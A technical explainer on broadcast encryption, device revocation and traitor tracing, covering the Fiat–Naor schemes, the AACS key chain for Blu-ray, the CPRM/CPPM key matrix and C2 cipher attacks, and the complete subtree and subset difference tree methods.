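# Broadcast encryption, device revocation and traitor tracing in practice: AACS and its lessons for AI chips

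## What broadcast encryption and traitor tracing do

Broadcast encryption encrypts one message for many receivers so that a chosen set of them cannot read it. Traitor tracing uses a pirate device, a leaked key or a leaked copy to identify the legitimate device it came from. Cryptographers gave both problems their present form in the early 1990s, with pay television as the standard example. A decade later, a group of film, electronics and software companies built both into the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the copy protection system for Blu-ray discs and their short-lived rival, HD DVD.

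### One disc for every player

Film discs are hard to protect because the factory presses one version, and every copy has to play in every licensed player, including models not yet designed. Jin and Lotspiech (2007), in *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, an account of AACS by two IBM researchers, put the market at a billion players or more. A player may never be connected to a network. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, call such a device a stateless receiver. It has the keys its maker installed and whatever is on the disc being played, and it can't be relied on to remember or fetch anything else.

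Some players will leak their keys. Naor and colleagues assumed that attackers would reverse-engineer devices or exploit sloppy manufacturing. The system cannot recall or update a compromised player. It can only change what goes onto future discs, so those discs must include information about which players to exclude. This exclusion, called revocation, makes new protected content unreadable to particular devices or key sets.

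Broadcast encryption and traitor tracing rely mainly on three tools. A symmetric key is a secret number that both encrypts and decrypts data; AACS uses 128-bit keys with AES, a public standard cipher. A one-way function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Key derivation means computing one key from another, usually with a one-way function, so that anyone who has the first key can compute the second, but a thief who learns only the second cannot recover the first.

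The factory encrypts the film once for all players, under a 16-byte key. The remaining problem is delivering that key to the right players.

If every player holds the same secret, delivery is trivial but no single player can be revoked. Anyone who extracts the secret from one player has it for all of them, and changing it on new discs would lock out honest owners along with the thief. Jin and Lotspiech say the DVD's Content Scramble System was a shared-key scheme that could not revoke users. When pirates released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, the film studios had no way to make new discs unreadable to it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Loser DVD Copy Protection Take 2*, anybody who wanted to copy a DVD could then do so easily.

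At the other extreme, each player has its own key, and the disc carries the film's key encrypted separately for every player that hasn't been revoked. Leaving out a player's entry revokes it perfectly, but the list is enormous. AACS gives each device a 31-bit number, which allows about 2.1 billion devices, and the disc must also work in players that haven't been sold yet. At 16 bytes an entry, the full list would take about 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds, even without the film.

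A third idea is to make one key for every possible subset of players and give each player the keys of all the subsets it belongs to. The disc then needs a single encryption. With only a hundred players, though, each would have to store 2⁹⁹ keys, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

### The costs, and the first schemes that balanced them

Fiat and Naor (1994), in *Broadcast Encryption*, set out to find something between these extremes, and the quantities they traded against each other are still the ones that matter. Write N for the number of devices in the system, r for the number of revoked devices and t for the number of traitors, meaning devices whose secrets the attackers have pooled. A scheme then has three costs:

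- the message length, which on a disc is space taken from the film;
- the number of keys each device stores, in memory that has to stay secret;
- the work each device does to recover the common key.

Their starting point is to make one key for each device and give each device every key *except its own*. To revoke device 5, the center encrypts under key 5, which every other device holds. To revoke devices 5 and 9, it encrypts under the exclusive-or of keys 5 and 9, a bit-by-bit combination that requires both keys to compute. Devices 5 and 9 each lack one of them. The center does not have to send any key material, since each unrevoked device can compute the common key once it knows which devices are revoked.

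Each device needs about N keys but doesn't have to store them all. If the center generates all the keys from one seed through a one-way function, a device can compute its N keys from about log₂ N stored ones, or 31 for two billion devices.

The scheme is vulnerable to collusion. Devices 5 and 9 each hold the key the other is missing, so if their owners pool what they have, they can compute every key. Fiat and Naor therefore call the scheme 1-resilient, meaning that it withstands any excluded device acting alone.

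To withstand t colluding devices, they sort the devices into groups in many different ways, so that for any t devices at least one sorting puts each in a separate group. The center splits the message key into one piece per sorting and sends each piece to each group separately under the all-but-your-own scheme. A device needs every piece to recover the key. The t colluders miss at least one piece, because in the sorting that separates them each is the only colluder in its group, and the scheme withstands a single colluder.

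Their parameters are 2t² groups and t log₂ N sortings. For a billion devices and ten traitors, that is 300 sortings of 200 groups, or 60,000 encryptions. The message is a little under a megabyte, and each device holds about 9,000 keys. For a hundred traitors the message grows a thousandfold, to nearly a gigabyte. Fiat and Naor also give a more elaborate construction in which the message grows roughly with the square of t instead of the cube. In all these schemes the designer must guess t in advance, and a pirate who collects t + 1 players can break the system. AACS adopted a scheme from Naor and colleagues that needs no such guess. It arranges the devices on a tree, and its message grows with r no matter how many of the revoked devices collude.

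### Finding the source of a leak

Revocation is useful only to someone who knows which device to revoke. Fiat and Naor illustrated this with pay television, where a subscriber opens a decryption box and duplicates it. If the broadcaster can examine the illegal box and identify at least one subscriber who contributed keys to it, it can revoke that subscriber's access and repeat this until the box stops working. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) gave the first schemes for identifying these subscribers.

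A toy scheme shows how keys can identify a device even when many devices share each key. The center numbers a billion devices in binary, with 30 digits each. It makes two keys for every digit position, one for 0 and one for 1, and gives each device the 30 keys that match its number. To send a message key, the center splits it into 30 pieces and encrypts each piece under both keys for its position, which takes 60 encryptions, or 960 bytes. A pirate box made from one device needs a working key in all 30 positions, and those keys reveal the device's number.

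Two traitors can defeat this scheme. If their numbers differ in every digit, they hold all 60 keys between them and can produce any number, including an innocent owner's. Real schemes use more keys per position so that a mixture of traitors' keys can still be traced to one of them. The overhead again depends on t. According to Naor and colleagues, the refined versions need a message of 4t keys and storage in each device that grows as t log N.

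The toy scheme has a second defect, which researchers took longer to notice. After the center finds a traitor, it cannot revoke the traitor, because about half a billion other players hold each of the traitor's 30 keys. Jin and Lotspiech argued from their work on AACS that tracing without revocation is practically useless, and that designers cannot easily add revocation afterwards. One of their examples was a scheme by Boneh, Sahai and Waters, which traces any number of colluding traitors with a message that grows only as the square root of N. Jin and Lotspiech noted that to revoke one traced device in that scheme, the center would also have to revoke every device with a higher number.

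### Who runs AACS, and how a player gets to the film

Eight companies founded AACS in July 2004: Disney, IBM, Intel, Matsushita (now Panasonic), Microsoft, Sony, Toshiba and Warner Brothers. A licensing company, AACS LA, administers it. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012) describes four roles. Studios supply the film and its usage rules. AACS LA generates the keys, gives player makers the sets of secret keys for their products, and decides which sets to revoke. Replicators, the licensed plants that press the discs, choose the keys for each film and encrypt it. Player makers build their secret keys into hardware or software, and their license requires them to treat these as highly confidential.

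AACS LA also signs a certificate for every protected disc and can cancel a certificate through a separate content revocation list, which blocks particular discs in all players. Broadcast encryption instead blocks particular players from all later discs.

The revocation news travels in the media key block, the data on a disc from which every non-revoked player computes a common secret, the media key. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) defines that step and the functions involved, and the Pre-recorded Video Book gives the rest of the chain. From the moment the disc goes in, the player does this:

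1. It starts with its device keys, a set of 253 secrets from AACS LA. It searches the media key block for the entry that applies to it and derives, from one of its device keys, the processing key that fits that entry.
2. With the processing key it decrypts the 16-byte entry and obtains the media key, K_m. Different players may use different entries and different processing keys, but all of them arrive at the same K_m.
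3. It reads the Volume ID, an identifier that the replicator assigns to the film, and computes the volume key: K_vu = AES-G(K_m, ID_v). AES-G is a one-way function made from the AES cipher. It decrypts its second input under the first and then combines the result with the second input by exclusive-or.
4. With the volume key it decrypts the title key, which the replicator chose at random and stored on the disc in encrypted form.
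5. With the title key it decrypts the film.

Revocation acts at the first step. A revoked player searches the block, finds no entry that applies to it, and must treat itself as revoked. Without a media key, it cannot carry out the other four steps. To revoke a player, AACS LA only has to supply a new block with a new media key; the film, the title key and the cipher can stay the same.

The replicator stores the Volume ID in a way that consumer recorders cannot reproduce, so a person who copies every ordinary bit of a disc onto a blank gets a copy that licensed players cannot unlock. The media key alone cannot unlock a film, because the Volume ID is also needed. And because AES-G is one-way, someone who learns one film's volume key cannot use it to compute the media key, which may also serve other films.

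### The three things a pirate can release

If an attacker has broken a player and can follow the whole chain, what happens next depends on what the attacker publishes. Jin and Lotspiech distinguish three kinds of attack by the evidence each leaves.

The attacker may publish the device keys or build them into a clone, a pirate player or program that opens discs for anyone. DeCSS followed this pattern, and the main defenses in AACS were meant to stop it. A clone is useful to pirates because it works on every disc, but it also puts them at risk because it contains secrets that only certain legitimate players have. The licensing agency, AACS LA, can test a clone in a laboratory with specially made media key blocks and learn from its responses which device keys it contains. The next production block then leaves those keys out. If the attacker has posted the device keys online, AACS LA can look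 up their owner in its records.

A more careful attacker keeps the device keys private and publishes only the volume key or title key of one film at a time. Every player that opens a given disc derives the same keys, so a published key doesn't reveal which player it came from. AACS LA anticipated this in its specification, reasoning that because revocation targets clones so precisely, attackers may give up on them and run servers that supply keys or films on request. It judged such servers more expensive and legally riskier for attackers. That may be true of a server that has to answer each request, but attackers can post a short key once and don't need to run a server.

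The third option is to publish the decrypted film. This also leaves the same evidence whoever does it, at least on a disc where all players decrypt identical pictures.

AACS had one defence against the second and third kinds, sequence keys. These are a second set of secrets that lead different players to different variants of the same film, so that a leaked key or copy again provides some evidence of its source. Sequence keys supplement the chain above. AACS LA calls the media key the fundamental protection of the system and describes sequence keys as a way to find hidden players so that they can be revoked.

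Even a perfect trace leaves the leaked film in circulation. Naor and colleagues acknowledged this limit before AACS existed, writing that copy protection can stop pirates from using the legitimate channel and force them to build their own, for example by laying a separate cable network, but that fighting this second channel needs other means. Revoking the player used to leak a film prevents that player from opening later releases, which either deters its owner or leads the pirate to buy another player.

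## Revocation with a matrix of shared keys: CPPM and CPRM

Products with revocable keys were on sale before AACS existed. DVD-Audio, a high-resolution music disc, was about to launch in 1999 with an improved Content Scramble System when DeCSS appeared. According to DVD and Beyond, a website about disc formats, it launched a year later with a new protection scheme, Content Protection for Pre-recorded Media (CPPM). A related scheme, Content Protection for Recordable Media (CPRM), covers recordings on DVDs and flash memory, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of 4C Entity, the licensing company of IBM, Intel, Matsushita and Toshiba. All four companies later helped to found AACS.

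Both schemes are based on a table of keys. Lotspiech and McCurley described it for television set-top boxes in *System for encrypting broadcast programs in the presence of compromised receiver devices*, a patent application that IBM filed in April 1998.

### One key from every column

The licensing agency fills a matrix with random keys and gives each device one key from every column. Thousands of devices may hold any given key, but the combination is normally unique to one device. (4C Entity also lets several devices share a whole set, and then a single revocation removes them all.)

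A toy matrix with four columns, A to D, and four rows has 16 keys. Each device holds one key from each column, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets. A device's name lists its row in each column, so device 2-3-1-4 holds keys A2, B3, C1 and D4. Each key belongs to 64 of the 256 devices.

Suppose a pirate extracts the keys of device 2-3-1-4. The agency can no longer use any of those four keys to deliver the media key. But 174 uncompromised devices hold at least one of them, so the agency needs a way to reach those devices through their other keys.

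Lotspiech and McCurley proposed encrypting a dummy number under a stolen key instead of the real number. Devices with that key compute a different result from the rest, which splits the devices into two pools. The agency can split the suspect pool again at another of the pirate's keys, and repeat this until the pirate is alone. Lotspiech and McCurley also proposed sending the other pools data for computing new device keys. The published CPRM block keeps the splitting but has no step for these updates, which stateless players can't be relied on to store.

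### Reading the block, column by column

4C Entity's *Content Protection for Recordable Media Specification* (2010) defines the media key block as a series of records, which a device reads in order:

1. A verification record contains a fixed pattern encrypted under the correct media key. A device can use it to check whether the key it has computed is the right one.
2. The first column has one 8-byte entry per row. The device goes to the entry for its own row and decrypts it with its key for that column. Most devices now have the media key and can stop. Devices whose key is on the stolen list get a different number, a link key, which does not open the film.
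3. Each later column is conditional. Its header is encrypted under a link key, and a device tries the header with whatever number it currently has. If the fixed pattern doesn't appear, the device skips the column. If it does appear, the device decrypts its entry twice, first with the link key and then with its own device key for that column. The result is either the media key or the next link key.
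4. In the last column, the entries under stolen keys contain zero instead of another link key.

4C Entity never uses zero as a real media key, so a result of zero means that the device's keys are revoked. The device must then stop the session, and it may show a diagnostic code for a service technician. A pirate clone can ignore the requirement to stop, but it still lacks the media key it needs to decrypt the content.

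For the toy matrix with device 2-3-1-4 revoked, the block works out as follows.

| Column | Devices that can open it | Rows with the media key | Row with something else | Devices that get the media key here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 256 | 1, 3, 4 | 2: first link key | 192 |
| B | 64 with the first link key | 1, 2, 4 | 3: second link key | 48 |
| C | 16 with the second link key | 2, 3, 4 | 1: third link key | 12 |
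| D | 4 with the third link key | 1, 2, 3 | 4: zero | 3 |

All 255 innocent devices get the media key. Device 2-3-4-4, for example, shares three of its four keys with the pirate. Key A2 gives it the first link key, and B3 gives it the second. Its column C key, C4, gives it the media key because the pirate doesn't have C4, so the device doesn't need D4.

The block takes 192 bytes, including headers. A list with one 8-byte entry for each unrevoked device would take 2,040 bytes. The saving grows with the number of devices, because the size of the block depends on the size of the matrix and not on how many devices are in use. Each device stores only 112 bytes of keys (16 keys of 56 bits).

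### How the matrix fills up

When a second device, 4-1-3-2, is revoked, each column has two stolen keys. Any device whose four keys are all stolen ends at zero, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such devices. Two are the pirate's, and the other 14 belong to innocent owners. If a third revoked device differs from the first two in every column, 78 innocent devices are cut off. A fourth of the same kind uses up all 16 keys, and no device can play new discs.

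The agency cannot safely avoid the 14 casualties by giving the two stolen keys in column A different link keys. Each pirate device would then get its own chain of later columns. In the chain for device 2-3-1-4, B3 would be the only stolen key in column B, so B1 would still lead to the media key. A pirate with both devices could enter that chain with A2 from device 2-3-1-4 and then use B1 from the other device. To withstand pirates who pool their keys, the agency must treat every stolen key as stolen in every chain.

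For a matrix with A rows and C columns and r revoked devices, whose keys the agency assigned at random, the chance that an innocent device has lost every key is about

(1 − (1 − 1/A)^r)^C.

The inner part is the chance that at least one of the r revoked devices held the device's key in a given column. The device is cut off only if this happens in all C columns.

Lotspiech, Mirles and colleagues, in *Coincidence-free media key block for content protection for recordable media*, another IBM patent, expected about 25,000 entries per column on a DVD-Audio disc. An example in the CPRM specification has 16 columns. Together these make a block of 3.2 million bytes. In a population of a billion players, the formula gives:

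| Revoked devices | Innocent devices cut off |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | practically none |
| 10,000 | about 20 |
| 25,000 | about 650,000 |
| 50,000 | about 98 million |

Revocation locks out almost no honest owners at first, but the number rises steeply as revocations accumulate. Changing the shape of the matrix without changing its total size makes little difference. With 32 columns of 12,500 rows, about five honest devices instead of 20 would lose access after 10,000 revocations, but every device would have to protect twice as many secret keys.

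Careful key assignment helps protect innocent devices while few have been revoked. *Method for assigning encryption keys*, a patent by Lotspiech, Naor and colleagues, uses an error-correcting code to choose each device's keys. Such a code is a list of words that differ from one another in many positions, so devices assigned different words share few keys. If no two devices share more than two of their 16 keys, for instance, the agency has to revoke at least eight devices before any innocent one can be cut off. This guarantee means little after thousands of revocations.

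### The factor of 25

Naor and colleagues compared the matrix with their own subset difference method, the tree scheme that AACS later adopted. They gave both schemes the 3 megabytes that a DVD-Audio disc reserves for the media key block, and kept the other parameters the same, including the total number of devices and the number of manufacturers. The matrix could revoke up to about 10,000 devices, and the subset difference method up to 250,000. Lotspiech, one of the three authors, had also co-invented the matrix, so he knew the older system well.

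The figure of 10,000 agrees with the formula above, under which collateral damage becomes noticeable at about that number. The matrix's limit therefore depends on how many innocent players the licensing agency is willing to cut off, and an agency willing to cut off a few thousand could revoke more.

Reaching the full 250,000 revocations depends on favorable conditions, because 3 megabytes then leaves only 12 bytes per revoked device. Naor and colleagues' method needs 1.25 entries per revoked device on average, which is 10 bytes if entries stay at 8 bytes each. In the worst case it needs nearly two entries, or almost 16 bytes, which is more than the space allows. The 16-byte entries that AACS later used would also reduce the number of revocations that fit, both for this method and for the matrix.

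Naor and colleagues attribute part of the gain to group revocation. On a tree, the agency can give one manufacturer's players neighboring positions and then revoke them all with about as much revocation data as a single device requires. The matrix doesn't allow this because a manufacturer's devices are scattered over its rows, so revoking them all invalidates a large share of the keys in every column.

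The tree never cuts off an innocent device, however many devices the agency revokes, but the matrix can. Its designers must also decide in advance how many revocations to allow for, because the matrix needs at least as many rows as the number of devices they expect to revoke.

### Short keys and a partly secret cipher

DVD and Beyond says CPPM uses 128-bit keys, but the device keys in IBM's patent and in the CPRM specification have 56 bits. Guessing a 56-bit key takes 2⁵⁵ attempts on average, or about 36 quadrillion.

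Lotspiech, Mirles and colleagues noticed that a large matrix would make the search much easier. Each column contains the same media key encrypted under 25,000 different keys. A pirate who already knows the media key can encrypt it under a guessed key and look for the result anywhere in the column. A match with any entry is enough, so the search takes about 3 trillion guesses. They proposed combining the media key with the row number before encrypting it, so that each row encrypts a different value and the pirate must test each guess against one row at a time. The CPRM specification does this with both the column and row numbers.

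Both schemes encrypt with C2, short for Cryptomeria, a cipher that 4C Entity designed for them. It works on 64-bit blocks in ten rounds. Its central component is an S-box, a table that replaces each byte with another. 4C Entity published the design but kept the S-box as a trade secret, as Weinmann (2008) noted in a seminar talk, *Algebraic S-Box Recovery*. He could recover the table from an eight-round version of the cipher.

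In 2009 Borghoff, Knudsen and colleagues, in *Cryptanalysis of C2*, attacked all ten rounds under three different assumptions.

An attacker who can choose the key and have a device encrypt chosen texts can recover the secret table with 2²⁴ encryptions, about 17 million. The attack uses a key for which the cipher looks up only three entries of the table while preparing its rounds. The attacker prepares one text for every possible combination of values of those entries, then compares the device's outputs with the outputs expected for each combination. Preparing the texts took 96 hours of computing, and the recovery then took less than 30 seconds on an ordinary PC.

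If the attacker knows the table but not the key, the attack needs about 2⁴⁸ texts, 128 times fewer than the number of keys a search would try. The attacker has to submit these texts to a device that contains the key and see the results, which would take almost nine years at a million texts a second. Borghoff and colleagues acknowledged that a plain search might be quicker in practice, because many computers can share it. Volunteers had tried such a search and failed because they guessed the table wrong.

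If the attacker knows neither the 56-bit key nor the secret table, 2,104 bits are secret, and the attack needs about 2⁵³·⁵ texts. The table therefore added almost nothing to the security of the key, and Borghoff and colleagues suggested that a longer key would probably have been better.

Revocation still works despite these results. An attacker who works out one device key by guessing or cryptanalysis can read every block that delivers the media key under it. The agency can respond by treating that key as stolen. With a billion players and 25,000 rows, about 40,000 devices share each key. Those devices move on to the next column, and none loses access. But the agency can't trace the key to a device, because the attacker may not have opened one. If guessing became easy, an attacker could replace each key as quickly as the agency revoked it on new discs.

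The 2010 specification adds the AES cipher, with 128-bit keys, to encrypt content and the keys that unlock it. It keeps C2 for other tasks, such as authentication between a device and an SD card, and its procedure for the media key block still uses C2 and 56-bit keys.

### Revocation on media already sold

CPRM has separate rules for recordable DVDs, portable ATA storage and SD memory cards. An SD card keeps access keys in a protected area, and 4C Entity does not allow backup copies of the files there. A device that moves a recording to another card has to erase the keys from the old one, and a backup would let the user restore them.

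Because these media are writable, 4C Entity could allow a recorder to add newer revocation information to a card already in use, which is impossible with a pressed disc. The specification calls this addition a media key block extension. The recorder first obtains a recent block, for example along with purchased music. It computes the card's existing media key and uses it to turn the first column of the new block into a conditional column by adding an outer layer of encryption to each of its entries. It then writes the result to the card, decrypts the keys of any existing recordings, and encrypts them again under the new media key.

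A device now has to process the old block before it can process the new one. A device revoked by either block can't read the card, including recordings made before the update. An extension can therefore revoke devices but not restore them, and a recorder can safely add one even to a card whose original block someone may have tampered with. The recorder must also check that the new block produces the correct media key, and erase the block if it doesn't, so that a faulty extension can't make the card unusable.

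The weakness is that 4C Entity requires every device to read extensions in applications that support them, but doesn't require any recorder to add them. A pirate who wants to keep using a revoked player can avoid recorders that do.

There is little evidence of how 4C Entity used these powers. Its specification describes the format for revocation but doesn't list any revoked devices. Each block includes a revision number, which starts at zero and increases whenever 4C Entity updates the revocation information. The number is not encrypted, so one could compare discs and cards from different years to see how often updates reached the shops.

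In July 2005, about five years after DVD-Audio went on sale, CDRinfo's *DVD Audio Encryption Scheme Cracked* (2005) reported that CPPM had been broken. A DVD-Audio disc, unlike a memory card, has its media key block pressed into it, so 4C Entity could respond only on later discs.

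## Revocation with key trees: complete subtree and subset difference

The matrix eventually cuts off honest owners because its groups of devices overlap at random. Naor and colleagues instead arranged the devices on a binary tree, so that the center, which issues the keys and prepares the messages, can always find groups that together contain every good device and no revoked ones. They gave two methods, complete subtree and subset difference, and AACS uses the second.

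### Covering the good devices with fixed groups

Both methods belong to a family that Naor and colleagues call subset-cover schemes. Before any device ships, the center fixes a collection of subsets of the devices and assigns one long-lived key to each subset. Each device receives secrets that give it the keys of all the subsets it belongs to, and of no others. To send a message that the revoked devices cannot read, the center does four things:

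1. It picks a fresh random session key. In AACS this is the media key.
2. It chooses subsets from the collection that together contain every non-revoked device and no revoked one. This choice is the cover.
3. It encrypts the session key once under the key of each subset in the cover, and sends the results with a list of the subsets it used.
4. It encrypts the message itself once, under the session key.

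A good device finds the subset in the list that contains it, works out that subset's key, and decrypts one entry, however many devices the center has revoked. The message has one entry for each subset in the cover, so the designer wants a collection with enough subsets to keep covers small without making devices store too many keys.

Naor and colleagues point out that the matrix also fits this description, with one subset for each cell of the table. Unlike in the ideal case, a good device may belong to several subsets in the cover, which is harmless, or to none.

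### Complete subtree

The devices are the leaves of a binary tree. The tree below has eight devices, and each inner node is named after the leaves under it. Asterisks mark devices 2 and 5, which the center wants to revoke.

```
                 0–7
            /           \
         0–3             4–7
        /    \          /    \
     0–1     2–3     4–5     6–7
     / \     / \     / \     / \
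    0   1   2*  3   4   5*  6   7
```

In the complete subtree method, each subset is the group of leaves below a node, and every node has its own random key. A device stores the keys of the nodes on the path from its leaf to the root. Device 3 stores four keys, for nodes 3, 2–3, 0–3 and 0–7.

The center finds the cover by drawing the paths from the revoked leaves up to the root. The revoked devices hold every key on these paths, so the center cannot use those keys. Where only one child of a node is on a path, the other child heads a subtree with no revoked devices, and the center adds that subtree to the cover. The path from device 2 gives the subtrees {3} and {0, 1}, and the path from device 5 gives {4} and {6, 7}. The cover has four subtrees, so the center encrypts the session key four times.

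With N devices and r of them revoked, the cover has at most r log(N/r) subsets, where the logarithm is to base 2. The worst case occurs when the revoked devices are spread evenly across the tree. Every node in the top log r levels then has revoked devices below both of its children, so these levels add nothing to the cover. Below them, each revoked device has its own path of log(N/r) levels, and each level adds one subtree. In the example, this gives 2 × log 4 = 4 subtrees.

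Naor and colleagues prove by induction on the depth that no other arrangement is worse. They assume that a tree of depth d with r revoked leaves never needs more than r(d − log r) subsets, and join two trees of depth d under a new root. If all r revoked leaves lie in one half, the other half adds one subset. If they lie in both halves, the new root adds none, and the two halves together need the most subsets when the revoked leaves divide equally. Either way the total is at most r(d + 1 − log r), which is the same formula for a tree of depth d + 1.

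In the complete subtree method, each device stores only log N + 1 keys, but the message is long. Revoking one device out of 2³¹ takes 31 encryptions, one for each level of the tree below the root.

### Subset difference

The second method shortens the message by adding many more subsets. A subset S(i,j) consists of all the devices below node i except those below node j, where j lies under i. In the example, S(0–3, 2) is the set {0, 1, 3}, and S(4–7, 5) is {4, 6, 7}. These two sets contain every good device, so the center needs two encryptions instead of four. Every subtree from the first method except the whole tree is still available, since it equals its parent's subtree minus its sibling's. The whole tree gets a special key, used when no device is revoked.

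To find the cover in general, the center again draws the paths from the revoked leaves to the root and splits them into chains. A chain starts at the root or just below a fork and runs down to the next fork or revoked leaf. One subset covers everything that hangs off a chain, namely the subtree rooted at the chain's top node minus the subtree rooted at its bottom node. In the example, the paths fork at the root, so the left chain runs from 0–3 through 2–3 to 2, and the right one from 4–7 through 4–5 to 5. A chain of a single node needs no subset because nothing hangs off it.

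The number of chains limits the message length. Every chain ends at a revoked leaf or at a fork, and a binary tree with r leaves has r − 1 forks, so there are at most r + (r − 1) = 2r − 1 chains and at most as many subsets. Some arrangements reach this bound. Revoking devices 0 and 2 in the small tree takes three subsets, {1}, {3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, which are the same three the complete subtree method uses.

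Subset difference reduces the number of subsets most when a large subtree contains only one revoked device, because one subset then replaces a series of complete subtrees. The reduction is smaller when revoked devices are crowded together. *Subset-Difference based Key Management for Secure Multicast* (Lotspiech, Naor and Naor, 2001) gives an example of a tree with 32 leaves, 12 of them revoked, in which six subsets cover the rest, compared with ten complete subtrees.

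For devices revoked at random, the average is well below 2r − 1 subsets, because many chains near the top of the tree consist of a single node and need no subset. A chain with k revoked devices below it needs a subset only if all k fall on the same side of the node above, which has a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵏ⁻¹. There are at most r/k such chains. Summing r/k × 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ over all k gives the average-case upper bound that Naor and colleagues prove, 2 ln 2 × r, or about 1.38r subsets. Their simulations gave about 1.25r.

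Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2012), in *Complete Tree Subset Difference Broadcast Encryption Scheme and its Analysis*, later derived an expression for the average in a very large tree. It was below 1.25r for every r they tried, though they did not prove that this always holds. They also showed that the worst case cannot exceed half the number of devices, a limit that matters only when a large share of the devices is revoked. According to their review of earlier work, the standard deviation is small compared with the average in large systems, so the average is a fair guide to any particular random set of revoked devices.

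### Storing labels instead of keys

The new subsets create a storage problem. In the small tree, a device belongs to 4 subsets under complete subtree and 17 under subset difference. With 2³¹ devices, it belongs to 32 and about 8.6 billion. If each subset had its own 16-byte key, a player would need about 137 gigabytes of secret memory, nearly all of it for subsets that the center will never use.

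Naor and colleagues avoid this by having devices compute the keys from a few stored values. They use a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random input into a longer output that no feasible computation can distinguish from random. Their generator triples the input's length, so a 16-byte input gives 48 bytes, which they split into left, middle and right thirds.

For the subsets S(i,j) that start from an inner node i, the center gives i a random 16-byte label. It runs the label through the generator, uses the left third of the output as the label of the left child and the right third as the label of the right child, and repeats this down to the leaves. The middle third of the output for node j is the key of S(i,j). The center does this for every inner node i, with a new random label each time, so a node deep in the tree has a separate label for each of its ancestors.

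Anyone who has a node's label can compute the labels and keys of everything below that node, but nothing above it. A device should be able to compute the key of S(i,j) unless j lies on its own path. The center therefore gives it the labels of the nodes that hang just off the path from i down to its leaf. For the subsets that start at node 0–3, the four devices below it get these labels:

| Device | Stored labels | How it gets the key of S(0–3, 2) |
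|---|---|---|
| 0 | nodes 2–3 and 1 | derives the label of leaf 2 from that of node 2–3, then takes the middle third |
| 1 | nodes 2–3 and 0 | same as device 0 |
| 2 | nodes 0–1 and 3 | cannot |
| 3 | nodes 0–1 and 2 | takes the middle third directly |

Device 2 lacks the labels of its own leaf and all the nodes above it, and it cannot compute labels upward from the ones it has.

A device stores k labels for each ancestor k levels above it. In a tree with 31 levels, it stores 31 + 30 + … + 1 = 496 labels, plus one key for the case where no device is revoked. In general, the total is ½ log² N + ½ log N + 1. To use a label, the device runs the generator at most 31 times and then does one decryption.

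The center itself can store even less. It can compute each of the two billion labels from the node's name and one master secret, instead of storing random ones. Anyone who steals that secret can compute every key in the system, so Naor and colleagues suggest dividing it among several servers.

### The price for two billion devices

With N = 2³¹ devices, r = 1,000 of them revoked and 128-bit keys, the two methods compare as follows.

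| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets in the collection | 4.3 billion | 129 billion |
| Secrets in each device | 32 | 497 |
| Secret memory in each device | 512 bytes | 7,952 bytes |
| Encryptions, at most | 21,034 | 1,999 |
| Size of those entries | 337 kilobytes | 32 kilobytes |

If the thousand devices are selected at random, the subset difference method needs about 1,250 encryptions, or 20 kilobytes. The message must also include identifiers for the subsets it uses, which take 4 or 5 bytes per subset in a plain list.

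Subset difference makes the message about ten times shorter, but each device must protect about fifteen times as many secret bytes. Even 337 kilobytes would not have mattered much on a disc with room for many gigabytes, but the gap grows with the number of revocations. A DVD-Audio disc reserves 3 megabytes for its media key block. With 16-byte entries, that would leave room for about 10,600 revocations under the complete subtree method, which is roughly the matrix's limit too. Subset difference would allow about 94,000 in the worst case and 150,000 if the revoked devices were scattered at random.

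Naor and colleagues describe a way to shrink the entries when the session key is shorter than the long-lived keys. The center publishes one random number and encrypts it under each subset key. Each entry is the session key combined by exclusive-or with an equal number of leading bits from the result. A 56-bit session key then needs 7 bytes per entry, while the subset keys keep their full 128 bits. The method does not shorten the entries for a 128-bit session key.

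A shorter list of entries also makes other defenses more practical. Pirates may pass on the tiny session key instead of the film, and Naor and colleagues note that the center could respond by encrypting different parts of the film under different session keys. Every entry must then be repeated for each session key. For a film in 100 parts and 1,000 revoked devices, that is at most 3.2 megabytes with subset difference and nearly 34 megabytes with complete subtrees. The pirates would have to distribute 100 keys instead of one, but that is still only 1.6 kilobytes.

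### What a coalition of revoked devices can learn

Pooling keys defeats Fiat and Naor's first scheme, but revoked devices gain nothing from it in the complete subtree method, because all the keys are independent random numbers and no revoked device belongs to any subset in the cover. In the subset difference method the keys are related to each other, so showing that revoked devices don't hold a key isn't enough to show that they can't compute it.

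Naor and colleagues require key-indistinguishability. This means that for any subset in the collection, an attacker who has all the secrets of all the devices outside it cannot, by any feasible computation, tell the subset's key from a fresh random number.

The subset S(0–3, 2–3), which the center would use to revoke devices 2 and 3 together, illustrates why subset difference has this property. Devices 4 to 7 hold nothing derived from the label of node 0–3. Devices 2 and 3 together hold the labels of node 0–1, leaf 2 and leaf 3. The last two labels are the left and right thirds of the generator's output for node 2–3, and the subset's key is the middle third. If the two devices could tell that third from random, they would have broken the generator.

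This is also why the generator triples its input. If it only doubled it, the label of node 2–3 would have to serve as the key itself. The two pirates could not compute that label, but they could recognize it by running a candidate through the generator and comparing the results with the labels they hold, so the key would not meet the security definition.

Naor and colleagues then prove that key-indistinguishability, together with sound encryption, makes the whole scheme secure. The attacker in their theorem can choose which devices to corrupt as it goes along, influence what the center encrypts, and send fake messages to uncorrupted devices to see how they react. The scheme counts as secure if, once the center has revoked all the corrupted devices, the attacker still cannot tell an encrypted message from an encryption of random data.

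The proof replaces the entries of the message one at a time with encryptions of random numbers. Once all of them are replaced, the message contains no information about the session key, and the attacker could succeed only by breaking the cipher that encrypts the film. An attacker who succeeds against the genuine message must therefore start to fail at one of the replacements. That replacement changes a single entry, encrypted under the key of a subset that contains no corrupted device. To notice the change, the attacker would have to break the encryption or distinguish the subset's key from random, and the assumptions rule out both.

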